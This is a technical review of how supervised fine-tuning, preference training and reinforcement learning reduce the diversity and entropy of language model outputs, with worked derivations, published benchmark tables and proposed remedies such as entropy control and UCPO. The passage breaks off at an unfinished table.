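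The RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO, kept about 93 percent of the base model's diversity, so reinforcement learning alone is not the main cause of narrowing in this family. But most of these models had changed little in other respects, and a model that training barely changes will keep its diversity whatever the training method. The RL-Zero models solved between 50 and 61 percent of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model.

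Two RL-Zero models did improve a lot on the task they were trained for, so they make a better test. The one rewarded for following instructions rose from 45 to 60 percent on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions about format, and its answers there became slightly more varied. A version trained longer on code rose from under 20 percent to about 66 percent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Its correct programs were less varied in meaning than the base model's (0.07 against 0.12), but nearly as varied in syntax (0.58 against 0.59). These results fit the view that reinforcement learning can raise accuracy without a large loss of variety. But three of the six RL-Zero models lost about half their diversity on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, which the 93 percent average does not show.

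Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's answers are alike because it reasons its way to the same place each time, by making the Think models skip the reasoning and answer at once. They report that diversity didn't recover, and on 12 of the 15 tasks the finished model's diversity score rose only slightly or fell. But their own figures show a recovery in summarization. On Reddit posts, the score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it more than doubled on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The summaries also got much worse. On Reddit posts, they beat the reference summaries 13 percent of the time instead of 38 percent. For most tasks, then, the narrowing is in the weights and not in the habit of reasoning first. For summaries, skipping the reasoning brings back variety, but much of that variety probably comes from the summaries being worse.

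The sampling settings don't explain the results either. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favors likely tokens more than the 1.0 recommended for the base model. The lower temperature reduced the base model's diversity by about 11 percent, far less than the drop SFT caused in Think.

### Removed errors and lost alternatives

Some of the lost variety is harmless because it consisted of wrong answers. A model that gives nine different wrong answers to a sum has more varied output than one that gets it right every time. Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of errors from the loss of variety among correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers, measuring diversity among all sixteen answers and then among only the correct ones. If training had only removed errors, diversity among the correct answers would stay the same.

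The table applies this to the finished Instruct model. The last column divides the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers, using the published scores.

| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
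| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety came from incorrect answers, but on the other five tasks, most of it came from correct ones. The shares are similar for the finished Think model.

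Karouzos and colleagues state somewhat lower shares for IFEval (83 percent) and mathematics (57 to 64 percent), and a much lower share for MBPP (38 percent). The table's figure for MBPP is 62 percent, which leaves 38 percent due to errors, so they may have reported the share due to errors by mistake. A comparison of program structure supports the higher figure. Among correct MBPP programs, the structural difference score fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think, while on HumanEval it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53.

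The method is less reliable when the base model rarely succeeds. Diversity among correct answers can be measured only on problems with at least two correct samples, so the base model's figure comes from the problems it can solve, a smaller set than the trained model's. The HumanEval row is the least reliable because fewer than one in five of the base model's programs passed.

An objective swap needs variety among correct answers, because someone who replaces a scorer for correctness with one for elegance or brevity still wants programs that run. On MBPP, the Instruct model produces more working programs than the base model, but they vary much less, so the new scorer would have much less variety to select from.

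Majority voting draws sixteen answers and returns the most common one, without a scorer. On GSM8K, it raised the base model's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, from 56 to 80 percent, and the RL-Zero models' by 22 to 26 points. Think gained 0.4 points. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that voting can't help when the answers are nearly identical. But Think had almost no room to improve, because it already answered 93 percent of the problems correctly on the first attempt, and at least one of its sixteen answers was right on only about 95 percent.

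Their comparison at equal accuracy is more informative. On MATH-Algebra, Think with its reasoning suppressed and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both solved about 49 percent of problems on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, while Think gained 7. With sixteen answers per problem, the RL-Zero model got at least one right on 79 percent of problems and Think on 68 percent. A scorer that always picked a correct answer when there was one would therefore have done better with the RL-Zero model, though Think had not been trained to answer with its reasoning suppressed.

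The voting gains, however, can't come from variety among correct answers, because all correct solutions to an algebra problem end in the same value and count as the same vote, whatever method they use. Voting helps when the wrong answers differ and split their votes. The base model's correct MATH-Algebra answers were as varied as the RL-Zero model's and its accuracy was about the same, yet it gained only 9 points from voting. Gains from voting are therefore a poor guide to how well a generator would work with a new scorer.

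### Why preference training overshoots

DPO's effect on the Instruct line fits a known property of preference training, which is that it turns a modest majority preference into near-unanimity. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work this out for two possible answers. They give the example of a geometry problem for which 60 percent of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40 percent use coordinates. Reward models usually assume that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference in their rewards:

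p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Solving for the difference gives r₁ − r₂ = log(p/(1 − p)). Putting this into the formula for the optimum of KL-penalized training gives the odds of the majority answer in the trained model:

q₁/q₂ = (ref₁/ref₂) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Preference training raises the preference odds to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. Suppose the reference model uses the two methods equally often and β is 0.1. A 60–40 preference for classical constructions gives odds of 1.5, which training raises to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the trained model uses classical constructions 98.3 percent of the time. With an 80–20 preference, it would use them 99.9999 percent of the time. The trained model would match the 60–40 split only at β = 1.

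A new scorer that favored coordinate solutions would now need about 175 samples for a 95 percent chance of finding one, compared with five from the reference model. Even if the reference model had used coordinates nine times in ten, the trained model would use classical constructions 87 percent of the time.

Slocum and colleagues give a reason to think that some of this sharpening is useful. Raters often disagree because one of them was careless. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for training, raters disagreed 37 percent of the time, and much of that may be noise. If everyone would choose the same answer on reflection, pushing a 60 percent majority toward 100 percent corrects the error, much as a vote does. The same training also removes variation that nobody objects to. When raters only slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the optimal policy still chooses it nearly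 every time.

Their remedy is to split the KL penalty in two. One part, with weight β, keeps the model's answers plausible under the reference model. The other, with weight α, rewards high entropy. In ordinary training the two weights are equal. Separating them changes the optimum to

q(y) ∝ ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α),

so the exponent on preferences becomes 1/α. In the geometry example, doubling α to 0.2 while keeping β at 0.1 reduces the majority's share from 98 to 88 percent. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model, this gave more variety for less loss of quality than raising the temperature of a DPO model did. The best results came from values of α well short of 1, the setting that would reproduce the raters' preferences in proportion.

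*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the same point about amplification for rewards in general. When β is 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by e¹⁰, about 22,000. The paper also covers answers that earn exactly the same reward, as two correct proofs do under an automatic check. The ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, at any β. If the reference model writes one proof 8 percent of the time, another 2 percent, and wrong answers otherwise, training that eliminates the wrong answers raises the proofs to 80 and 20 percent, which is still four to one.

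At the optimum, two answers are equally likely only if the one that is rarer under the reference model has a reward higher by β times the logarithm of the ratio between their reference probabilities. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes adding that amount to the rewards of good but rare answers. For the two proofs and β = 0.1, this adds 0.1 · log 4, or about 0.14. In the paper's experiments on language models and models that design molecules, the method increased diversity without reducing quality.

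If equal rewards preserve the ratios between correct answers, the narrowing among correct answers in Olmo 3 must have another cause. The most likely cause is imitation of two teachers for Think and DPO's amplification of small preferences for Instruct. Olmo 3's final stage of reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so the formula doesn't describe it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximizing expected reward can itself cause collapse, and that weak regularization is only part of the explanation.

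In an early study, Kirk and colleagues found that increasing the KL penalty reduced both the diversity of summaries of the same post and their quality. In theory, a stronger penalty should preserve diversity by holding the model closer to its more varied starting point. They didn't explain the result, but one possible reason is that a real training run may not reach the optimum that the formula describes. Developers who want to preserve variety should therefore measure it rather than assume that a larger β will maintain it.

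### Different models, similar answers

If one generator has narrowed, an operator could collect drafts from several and let the new scorer choose among them. This works only if the models have narrowed in different directions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, and they report 25 of the models in detail. Each model wrote 50 answers per request, and the researchers measured how similar the answers' numerical representations were, with 1 meaning identical.

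When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from unconnected companies. Both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of phone cases. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and self-help. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share sources of data or train on text that other models wrote, but say the causes remain unclear.

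A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but noted that this only indicates the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) proposed a stricter comparison with answers to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8, since even answers with different ideas overlap. Any two descriptions of phone cases, for example, will share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary. This overlap doesn't explain all of the convergence, because pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Nobody has yet measured how similar the answers of 50 people would be.

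The best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two groups of answers, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and had a language model label the comparison in each of 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5 percent, a sculptor in 18.4 percent, a pickpocket in 16.4 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent. In the answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in 3.3 percent. Of the twelve subjects tested, time also drew some of the least varied answers.

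So the evidence shows one dominant idea with many rare alternatives, which is better for an objective swap than two tight clusters would be. If a single generator had the same shares as that 43-model pool, a scorer that rewarded anything except a river would need about 30 samples for a 95 percent chance of finding an alternative, and a scorer that rewarded only weaving would need about 90. Whether any single model has this range is unknown, because Schaeffer and colleagues counted the comparisons across all models together. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity, so a generator's ordinary samples understate the range available to an operator who can change the prompt as well as the scorer.

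Neither study compared these models with their base versions, so their results don't show how much of the similarity comes from post-training. They do suggest that pooling drafts from several models adds less variety than the number of models would imply.

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each answer and compared those ratings with scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges. The scores matched the human ratings less well on answers where people's tastes differed. An operator who swaps in a scorer for a minority taste may therefore have a less reliable scorer as well as fewer suitable drafts.

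### Does one answer now hold what several used to?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) interpret this pattern more favorably in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They argue that part of the diversity is lost because training filters out poor content, and much of the rest because a trained model combines points that a base model would have spread over several answers into one fuller answer. Suppose four answers from a base model each give a different argument about a rent cap, and four answers from its trained version each give all four arguments. The trained model's answers are nearly identical, but they include every argument the base model gave.

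The Olmo 3 results support the quality-control explanation for HumanEval but contradict it for IFEval, where 91 percent of the variety Instruct lost was among correct answers. Aggregation is harder to test, but it can't be the main explanation on several tasks, because a working program normally takes one approach to a problem and a story can't contain four alternative stories. On story prompts, variety of meaning fell by 63 percent in both the Think and Instruct lines, even though a language model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's about 97 percent of the time. Aggregation could explain more of the loss on PRISM, a set of questions about contested values, because the answers are long enough to cover several positions. Both lines lost 78 percent there. Karouzos and colleagues say their measures cannot determine which perspectives a model has lost, so their results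 don't settle whether aggregation explains the loss on contested questions, where it matters most.

The metaphor experiment contains a clear case of aggregation. Of the 750 answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, 132 listed several metaphors instead of choosing one, and most of these came from five of the 15 models. The effective number of different comparisons was 6.2 across all the answers and 1.9 across the 617 that chose a single metaphor. Of the 37 comparisons in the full set, 26 did not appear in those 617 answers.

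A single answer that lists several positions may serve a reader as well as several separate answers, or better, but it is less useful for best-of-N because the scorer can only choose between whole answers. If every draft presents four arguments about a rent cap, a scorer that rewards the tenants' case can pick the draft that gives that case the most weight, but it can't return an answer that makes only that case. Getting such an answer takes a new prompt or an editing step as well as a new scorer, even though the drafts already contain the argument.

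## Why does reinforcement learning on reasoning lower entropy, and can training prevent it?

In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning removed far less variety than SFT did, partly because most of the RL-Zero models had changed so little. Other runs reduce variety much more. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that GRPO cut the token entropy of Qwen3 models by nearly 90 percent. The narrowing comes from the many small steps by which training approaches an optimum. With a KL penalty, the optimum itself would preserve the relative probabilities of correct answers, because an automatic check gives them all the same reward, but many developers drop the penalty when they train on reasoning.

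### One step with two correct answers

Suppose a model solves a quadratic equation by factoring with probability 0.3 and by completing the square with probability 0.1, and gets it wrong with probability 0.6. Either method earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so the average reward J is 0.4. The model computes the probabilities from scores called logits, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. A policy-gradient step moves the logits in the direction that increases J fastest. For an answer y with probability π(y) and reward r(y), the gradient is

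∂J/∂z(y) = π(y) · (r(y) − J),

where z(y) is the answer's logit. This gives +0.18 for factoring, +0.06 for completing the square and −0.24 for a wrong answer. With a step size of 1, accuracy rises from 40 to 50 percent. The ratio between the two correct methods also grows, from 3 to 3 · e^0.12, or about 3.4, although the reward treats them alike.

The factor π(y) causes this. Training uses answers sampled from the model, so a method the model uses three times as often appears in three times as many of them. If each logit moved by r(y) − J alone, both methods would gain 0.6 and the ratio would stay at 3.

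The table follows the example further. The last two rows assume many very small steps.

| Point in training | Factoring | Completing the square | Wrong | Ratio of the two methods | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 3.0 | 0.90 |
| After one step of size 1 | 0.383 | 0.113 | 0.504 | 3.4 | 0.96 |
| 90% accuracy | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 8.0 | 0.64 |
| 99% accuracy | 0.950 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 24 | 0.22 |

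Completing the square becomes more common at first, as the model gives fewer wrong answers, and then becomes less common as factoring replaces it. Once the model reaches 99 percent accuracy, using a new scorer to select solutions that complete the square would take 75 samples for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If factoring had stayed only three times as common as completing the square, it would take 11.

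Entropy rises in the first step because the step takes probability away from the most common answer, which was wrong. But the correct methods are already becoming less evenly balanced.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that the reward itself does nothing to stop this. J is the sum of the probabilities of all correct answers, so any model that gives only correct answers reaches the maximum of 1. A model that always factors therefore scores the same as one that splits evenly between the methods, or any mixture in between, and the training steps determine which split results.

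They also show that under GRPO the logarithm of the ratio grows, on average, in proportion to the gap between the two probabilities, so an early lead tends to grow. A method that becomes rare enough stops appearing in the samples. If the model writes eight answers per problem, a method with a probability of 1 percent appears in fewer than 8 percent of batches. In the other batches it gets no reinforcement, and it loses probability whenever the common method gains. When Lochab and colleagues started a small artificial model with equal probabilities, GRPO still concentrated probability on a single correct answer, which varied by chance.

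These derivations give each method its own logit. In a real network the methods share weights, so reinforcing one can also make another more likely, and the ratio may grow faster or slower than in the example.

### Does higher accuracy have to cost entropy?

The best-known account of entropy collapse treats entropy as something that training spends. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, observed that without any measures to control it, entropy dropped sharply early in training and performance then leveled off. They fitted the relation

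R = −a · e^H + b,

where R is performance, H is token entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. Since e^H is the effective number of choices per token, performance on this formula rises in a straight line as that number shrinks toward 1. It reaches its ceiling, b − a, when entropy reaches zero. A run whose entropy has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 has already made 84 percent of the gain available to it.

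Cui and colleagues trace the fall to a covariance between how likely a token already is and how much the update raises its logit. When the covariance is positive, the update favors tokens that the model already favored, and entropy falls. In the quadratic example, the covariance starts at about −0.08 and turns positive as factoring takes over. In Cui and colleagues' runs, it stayed positive most of the time. They propose two remedies that act only on the tokens with high covariance: Clip-Cov blocks the update for some of them, and KL-Cov adds a KL penalty.

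Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, compared this covariance estimate with the measured change in entropy in three models and found almost no correlation (0.05 at most). They blame an assumption that entropy is the same for every prompt in a batch. Their own formula, which uses the entropy H at each position, reached correlations of about 0.4. It keeps the basic idea but adds a probability threshold of e^−H, which is one divided by the effective number of choices (25 percent for four effective choices). Rewarding a token above the threshold lowers entropy, and rewarding one below it raises entropy. Penalizing a token does the reverse. Entropy collapses when the updates that lower it, rewards for common tokens and penalties for rare ones, outweigh the updates that raise it.

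Training can raise accuracy without the loss of entropy that the fitted curve predicts. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adjustable bonus that kept entropy near its starting value of 0.37. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20 to 45 percent. Ordinary GRPO reached the same accuracy but ended with an entropy of 0.018. The two papers are compatible if the curve describes only runs without entropy control, which is how Cui and colleagues present it.

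Entropy is also a poor guide to how well a model performs. In the same experiments, where training used only mathematics, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.89 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, +0.63 on IFEval's format instructions, and between −0.15 and +0.42 on the mathematics benchmarks. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 71 percent of the competition problems in MATH500 even though its entropy had fallen almost to zero early in training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, also found that low entropy was sometimes just useful sharpening.

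### Settings that speed up the fall or reverse it

How fast entropy falls depends heavily on details of the training setup, including clipping. To save computation, developers usually generate one large batch of answers, split it into parts and update the model on each part in turn. After the first update, the remaining answers come from a slightly outdated model. GRPO therefore clips updates based on the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. It stops learning from a rewarded token once the ratio rises above an upper bound, usually 1.2, and from a penalized token once the ratio falls below a lower bound, usually 0.8.

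The upper bound mostly affects rare tokens. A rewarded token with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to about 1.2 percent before learning from it stops, while a token above 83 percent can never reach the bound. Clipping at the top therefore lowers entropy by blocking rewards for rare tokens, and clipping at the bottom raises it by blocking penalties for them. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found both effects even when the rewards were random, so they don't depend on the model learning anything useful.

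*Revisiting Entropy* varied these settings and others on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy and pass@64 averaged over the five mathematics benchmarks.

| Change to training | Final entropy | Accuracy of a single answer | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
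| Upper bound raised to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Lower bound cut to 0.72 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| No learning from below-average answers | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| No learning from above-average answers | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Splitting each batch into four updates instead of one raised accuracy by less than one point and lowered pass@64 by three points. The last two rows show that rewards cause the collapse more than penalties do. A model that learned only from its better answers lost nearly all its entropy, while one that learned only from its worse answers kept more entropy than any other variant.

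Avoiding near-total entropy collapse seems to improve pass@64, but raising entropy further does not. Of the paper's 19 variants, the nine that finished with an entropy below 0.1 had a pass@64 of 67.7 to 73.2 percent, and the ten above 0.1 had 72.0 to 75.8 percent. Among those ten, higher entropy didn't go with higher pass@64.

Less varied training data also lowers entropy. The same paper compares random subsets of the 17,000 training problems with subsets of the same size chosen by a clustering method meant to reduce variety. Training on the clustered subsets left the model with lower entropy at every size but one. A model trained on 616 clustered problems still performed about as well as one trained on all 17,000, so benchmark accuracy can fail to reflect the difference in entropy.

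Rounding errors during training can also lower entropy. Training software often rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format called BF16 before it computes the clipping ratio. Errors in a logarithm don't cancel out after exponentiation. For example, errors of +0.1 and −0.1 multiply the ratio by 1.105 and 0.905, which average slightly more than 1. Petrenko and colleagues prove that the computed ratio is therefore too high on average. Rewarded tokens hit the upper bound too early and penalized tokens hit the lower bound too late, and both errors lower entropy. The researchers removed the rounding and switched to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer precision. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on AppWorld, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, DAPO (a variant of GRPO with a higher upper bound) then went from entropy collapse to a rapid rise in entropy. Rounding may therefore have caused some of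 the collapse in earlier papers.

### Updates that hold entropy steady

The most direct remedy is to change the update whenever entropy drifts. Petrenko and colleagues propose two methods. The first, REPO, raises a token's advantage if the token is less likely than average at its position and lowers it if the token is more likely. This rewards rare correct tokens more and penalizes rare mistakes less. A controller doubles the strength of the correction when entropy is below its starting value and halves it when entropy is above. The second, ADAPO, controls entropy by moving the upper clipping bound between 1.2 and 1.32 while keeping the lower bound at 0.8. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the bounds depend on each token's probability, with looser bounds for rare tokens than for common ones.

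Both REPO and ADAPO kept entropy steady and gave higher accuracy than the methods they modify. They also left models easier to retrain. After training on competition mathematics, a REPO model learned AppWorld's tasks much better than a GRPO model did. This helps a developer who plans more training, but swapping objectives at inference time doesn't change the weights. The main results cover accuracy and entropy, not pass@k, so they don't show that a new scorer would have more good answers to choose from.

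It might not. In the quadratic example, the first step raised entropy while widening the gap between the two correct methods. A controller that monitors only total entropy would not have corrected that widening.

The evidence on Clip-Cov and KL-Cov is mixed. In *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training library verl, Cui and colleagues report that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as GRPO's plateau. Average accuracy rose from 38.6 to 40.6 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 percent in a 32-billion-parameter one. On pass@64, Clip-Cov scored highest of the 19 variants in *Revisiting Entropy*, while KL-Cov beat GRPO on two of Lochab and colleagues' three models and fell short on the third. But in one long run in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Clip-Cov's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8 percent to 0.2 percent within 400 steps, as the answers grew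 until they hit the length limit.

Hao and colleagues' method, STEER, is better supported. It uses their formula to predict how much each token's update will change entropy, and it shrinks the updates that would raise or lower entropy by a large amount. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, STEER's average accuracy was 48.6 percent, against 44.2 for GRPO. On AIME, a competition with 15 problems per exam, it also had the highest pass@256, pass@512 and pass@1024 of the methods they compared. So controlling entropy can improve pass@k, but an increase in entropy alone doesn't show that pass@k has improved.

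### Penalizing the loss of old answers

The usual KL penalty barely registers an answer that the model has stopped giving. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, reverse the direction and use the forward KL divergence,

KL(ref‖π) = Σ ref(y) log(ref(y)/π(y)),

which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 makes C far rarer, but the usual divergence rises only from 0.37 to 0.49 nats. The forward divergence rises from 0.78 to 1.99.

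DPH-RL first has the starting model answer each training problem eight times. The model then trains for reward, with no penalty, on all problems except those the starting model nearly always solved. On those, it trains only to stay close to the starting model's correct answers, which amounts to rehearsing them. One version measures closeness with forward KL, and another uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric alternative.

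Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on the Bird dataset. They tested it on Bird, on a second query dataset, Spider, and on mathematics, which this training did not include.

| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
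| Usual KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

DPH-RL clearly raised pass@k over GRPO. Its new divergences did better than the usual KL penalty on tasks unlike the training data, but only about as well on Bird itself. The direction of the divergence seems to matter, since pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1 to 82.5 and then 83.6 percent as Li and colleagues moved through intermediate divergences from near the usual KL toward forward KL.

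The usual penalty may have performed poorly because training stopped far from the optimum, where a weak penalty cannot offset the growing ratio between the probabilities of correct answers.

This protection can reduce single-answer accuracy. When Li and colleagues applied the JS term to every training problem, pass@16 rose to 76.6 percent on Bird and 90.3 percent on Spider, but single-answer accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4 percent, below GRPO's. They prefer to apply the term only to the problems that the starting model solved in all eight attempts, which made up 8 percent of the data. With this approach, pass@16 was still 73.5 percent on Bird and 87.2 percent on Spider, and single-answer accuracy on Bird was 61.4 percent.

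### Rewarding the rarer correct answer

Rehearsal preserves whatever balance the starting model had, while Lochab and colleagues aim for an equal split among all correct answers. One of their reasons is robustness. If four correct answers are equally likely and one becomes unusable, the model still gives a usable answer 75 percent of the time. A model that gives one of them 97 percent of the time might be left with 3 percent. This could happen when a new scorer rejects the model's favorite answer.

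Lochab and colleagues' method, UCPO, keeps GRPO's total credit for correct answers but divides a share τ of it among correct samples in inverse proportion to their probability. It divides the rest equally, as GRPO does. Suppose a batch contains three correct solutions by factoring, each with probability 0.3, and one by completing the square, with probability 0.1. GRPO gives each solution 25 percent of the credit. With τ = 0.5, UCPO gives the solution by completing the square 37.5 percent and each of the others about 21 percent. They prove that for any τ above zero, the only optimum is a model that gives every correct answer with equal probability and never gives a wrong one.

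They compared UCPO with GRPO and five other remedies on three models and five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows their accuracy figures averaged over the three models. The last column gives the share of a correct solution's mathematical expressions that appear in no other correct solution to the same problem.

| Method | Accuracy of a single answer | Pass@64 | Distinct expressions in correct solutions |
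|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.1% | 74.3% | 0.182 |
| KL-Cov | 40.5% | 75.3% | 0.174 |
| Entropy bonus in the objective | 40.3% | 75.2% | 0.154 |
| Entropy bonus in the advantage | 39.5% | 77.0% | 0.181 |
| Reward for pass@k | 35.5% | 76.3% | 0.187 |
| Less weight on easy problems | 39.2% | 76.7% | 0.184 |
| UCPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 0.215 |

UCPO had the highest pass@64 on all three models and was the only method that made correct solutions much more varied. Directly rewarding pass@k also improved pass@64, but it lowered single-answer accuracy by more than five points. The ordinary entropy bonus raised pass@64 by about one point and made correct solutions less varied. It encourages randomness everywhere, including in wrong answers and in wording.

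Small differences in the table mean little because each year's AIME has only 30 problems. UCPO's largest gain over GRPO, 13 points of pass@64 on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-7B, comes from solving four more problems.

Pass@64 also doesn't quite measure what swapping objectives requires, because it counts a problem as solved whether the 64 samples contain one correct method or ten. It can rise because the model finds an answer to a hard problem, even if its solutions to easy ones stay identical. The last column is a closer measure, and on it the entropy-based methods did no better than GRPO.

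UCPO can only spread probability over answers that the automatic check accepts. That would help with a new scorer that rewards short proofs or unusual methods, but not with a teacher's request for plausible wrong solutions for students to correct, because training still pushes the probability of wrong solutions toward zero.

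## Does a reasoning-trained model solve fewer problems than its base model when many samples are allowed?

A model's average accuracy can rise while the number of problems it can solve falls. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems with probability 0.05 per sample. After reinforcement learning, it solves 70 of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other 30. The table shows pass@k for both versions.

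| Samples per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 63.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 70.0% |
| 23 | 69.3% | 70.0% |
| 24 | 70.8% | 70.0% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 70.0% |

The base model solves more problems than the trained model from k = 24 samples onward. The curves would cross at the same point if the trained model solved each of the 30 hard problems once in a thousand tries, so a crossing doesn't prove that any solution has disappeared.

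This comparison favors the trained model in one way, because the scorer checks for correct answers, which is what training rewarded. If the trained model still solves fewer problems, it has lost coverage even on the objective it was trained for. The comparison favors the base model in another way, because pass@k assumes a scorer that makes no mistakes. With 24 samples, the base model in the example writes about one correct answer per problem, and the scorer has to identify it among about 23 wrong ones.

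### Crossing curves in real models

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on three kinds of task.

| Task | Starting models | Trained versions | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo models, Oat-Zero-7B, DAPO-32B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
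| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Questions about images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The same model after training on geometry problems | MathVista, MathVision |

The mathematics experiments applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. For programming and images, open projects usually start from models that have had supervised fine-tuning, because training from a base model is unstable. The programming results therefore compare two post-trained models.

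Yue and colleagues gave both versions of a model the same prompt, without worked examples, and let them write up to 16,384 tokens. They sampled with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, drawing 128 samples per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on AIME and AMC.

The trained models solved more problems with one sample, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, which contains undergraduate-level math and science questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 points with 128 samples. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO-32B led their base models by nearly 30 points with one sample, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples grew. Results on programming and image questions followed the same pattern.

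The trained models solved few problems that their starting models had not. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one range of LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems that the model nearly always solved and the number that it never solved, much as in the invented example.

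Yue and colleagues also tracked Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training on 2,000 competition math problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on those problems and on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
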